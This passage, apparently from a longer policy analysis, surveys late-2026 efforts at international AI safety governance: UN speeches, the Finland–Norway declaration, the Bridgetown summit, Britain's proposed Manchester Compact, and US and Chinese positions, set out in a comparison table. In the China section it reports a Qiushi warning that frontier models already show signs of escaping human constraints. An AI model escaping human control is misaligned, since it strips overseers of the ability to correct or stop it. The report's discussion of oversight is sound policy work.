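On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, addressed the Security Council and urged governments to cooperate on safety standards (Slashdot, *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs Urge UN Countries to Cooperate on AI Safety Standards*, 2026, summarising an Associated Press report). Altman said that no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable and called for global standards (Stanciuc, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, 2026). Guterres warned the same day against "a race to the bottom on AI safety" (Jamaica Gleaner, *UN chief urges global AI cooperation*, 2026).

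More than 20 countries, including Singapore, and the EU went further that week by signing a declaration led by Finland and Norway. It calls for binding international oversight of frontier models by governments instead of self-regulation by companies. The declaration is closer to the general aim of Belfield's agency than to OpenAI's voluntary standards.

Guterres returned to the subject on 23 November at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, attended by more than 250 representatives of governments, companies and other groups. He asked governments to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with credible and independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Xinhua's Chinese-language report adds that he saw no single model for every country. Countries could still cooperate through comparable tests, common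 terms and lessons from serious accidents. Safety institutes could provide all of these without a new treaty, although independent oversight would be harder to arrange.

The summit's Bridgetown Call to Action asks governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries. Participants also proposed regional pools of chips that would give every country basic computing power. This resembles the bargain behind the IAEA, but the reported proposals do not make access to the chips conditional on inspection. Finland's minister Lulu Ranne said the summit had heeded the declaration by Finland and Norway, according to Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety*.

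A week later Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out plans for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The United States and China, the two countries that the Finnish and Norwegian plan most needs to bind, are both in the G20, so Burnham will need their support.

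### What Washington and Beijing support

In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. President Trump has since accepted that AI has dangers, but on 19 November 2026 he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported. The American government would probably accept OpenAI's plan more readily than an agency with inspectors, because the plan gives the leading role to an American government office and leaves national laws unchanged.

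China has been more willing to build a new organisation. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably headquartered in Shanghai. The proposal emphasised cooperation and access to technology for developing countries more than inspection. Chinese officials also appear to take the hazard seriously. In November 2026 Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, which warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. The same month China's economic planning agency promised safety standards for the whole life of an AI system.

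| Element | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of serious incidents | Has discussed it with China | Has discussed it with the United States |
| Shared tests and technical standards | Tests models jointly with Britain | Plans national standards; absent from OpenAI's list of institutes |
| Limits on chip exports | Imposes them, but does not offer to lift them in return for safety certification | Opposes the American limits |
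| A new global organisation | Rejects centralised control | Proposes one for cooperation |
| International inspection of developers | Opposes it as part of its stand against international control | Has made no known offer to admit inspectors |

Only incident notices have visible support from both the United States and China, and even these were still under discussion in September. Technical standards are the next most feasible, because each country could adopt them under its own law. The chip controls that Trager and Belfield would use to enforce safety already exist, but the United States uses them to slow China. China would have little reason to accept safety inspections if the controls stayed in place afterwards.

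Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, supports independent checks but has not specified an international inspectorate. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, 2026) reports that Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British law. ICAO's founders, by contrast, could draw on existing national aviation rules.

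Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so a successor will have to pursue the one-year goal. The next round of the UN dialogue is due in May 2027.
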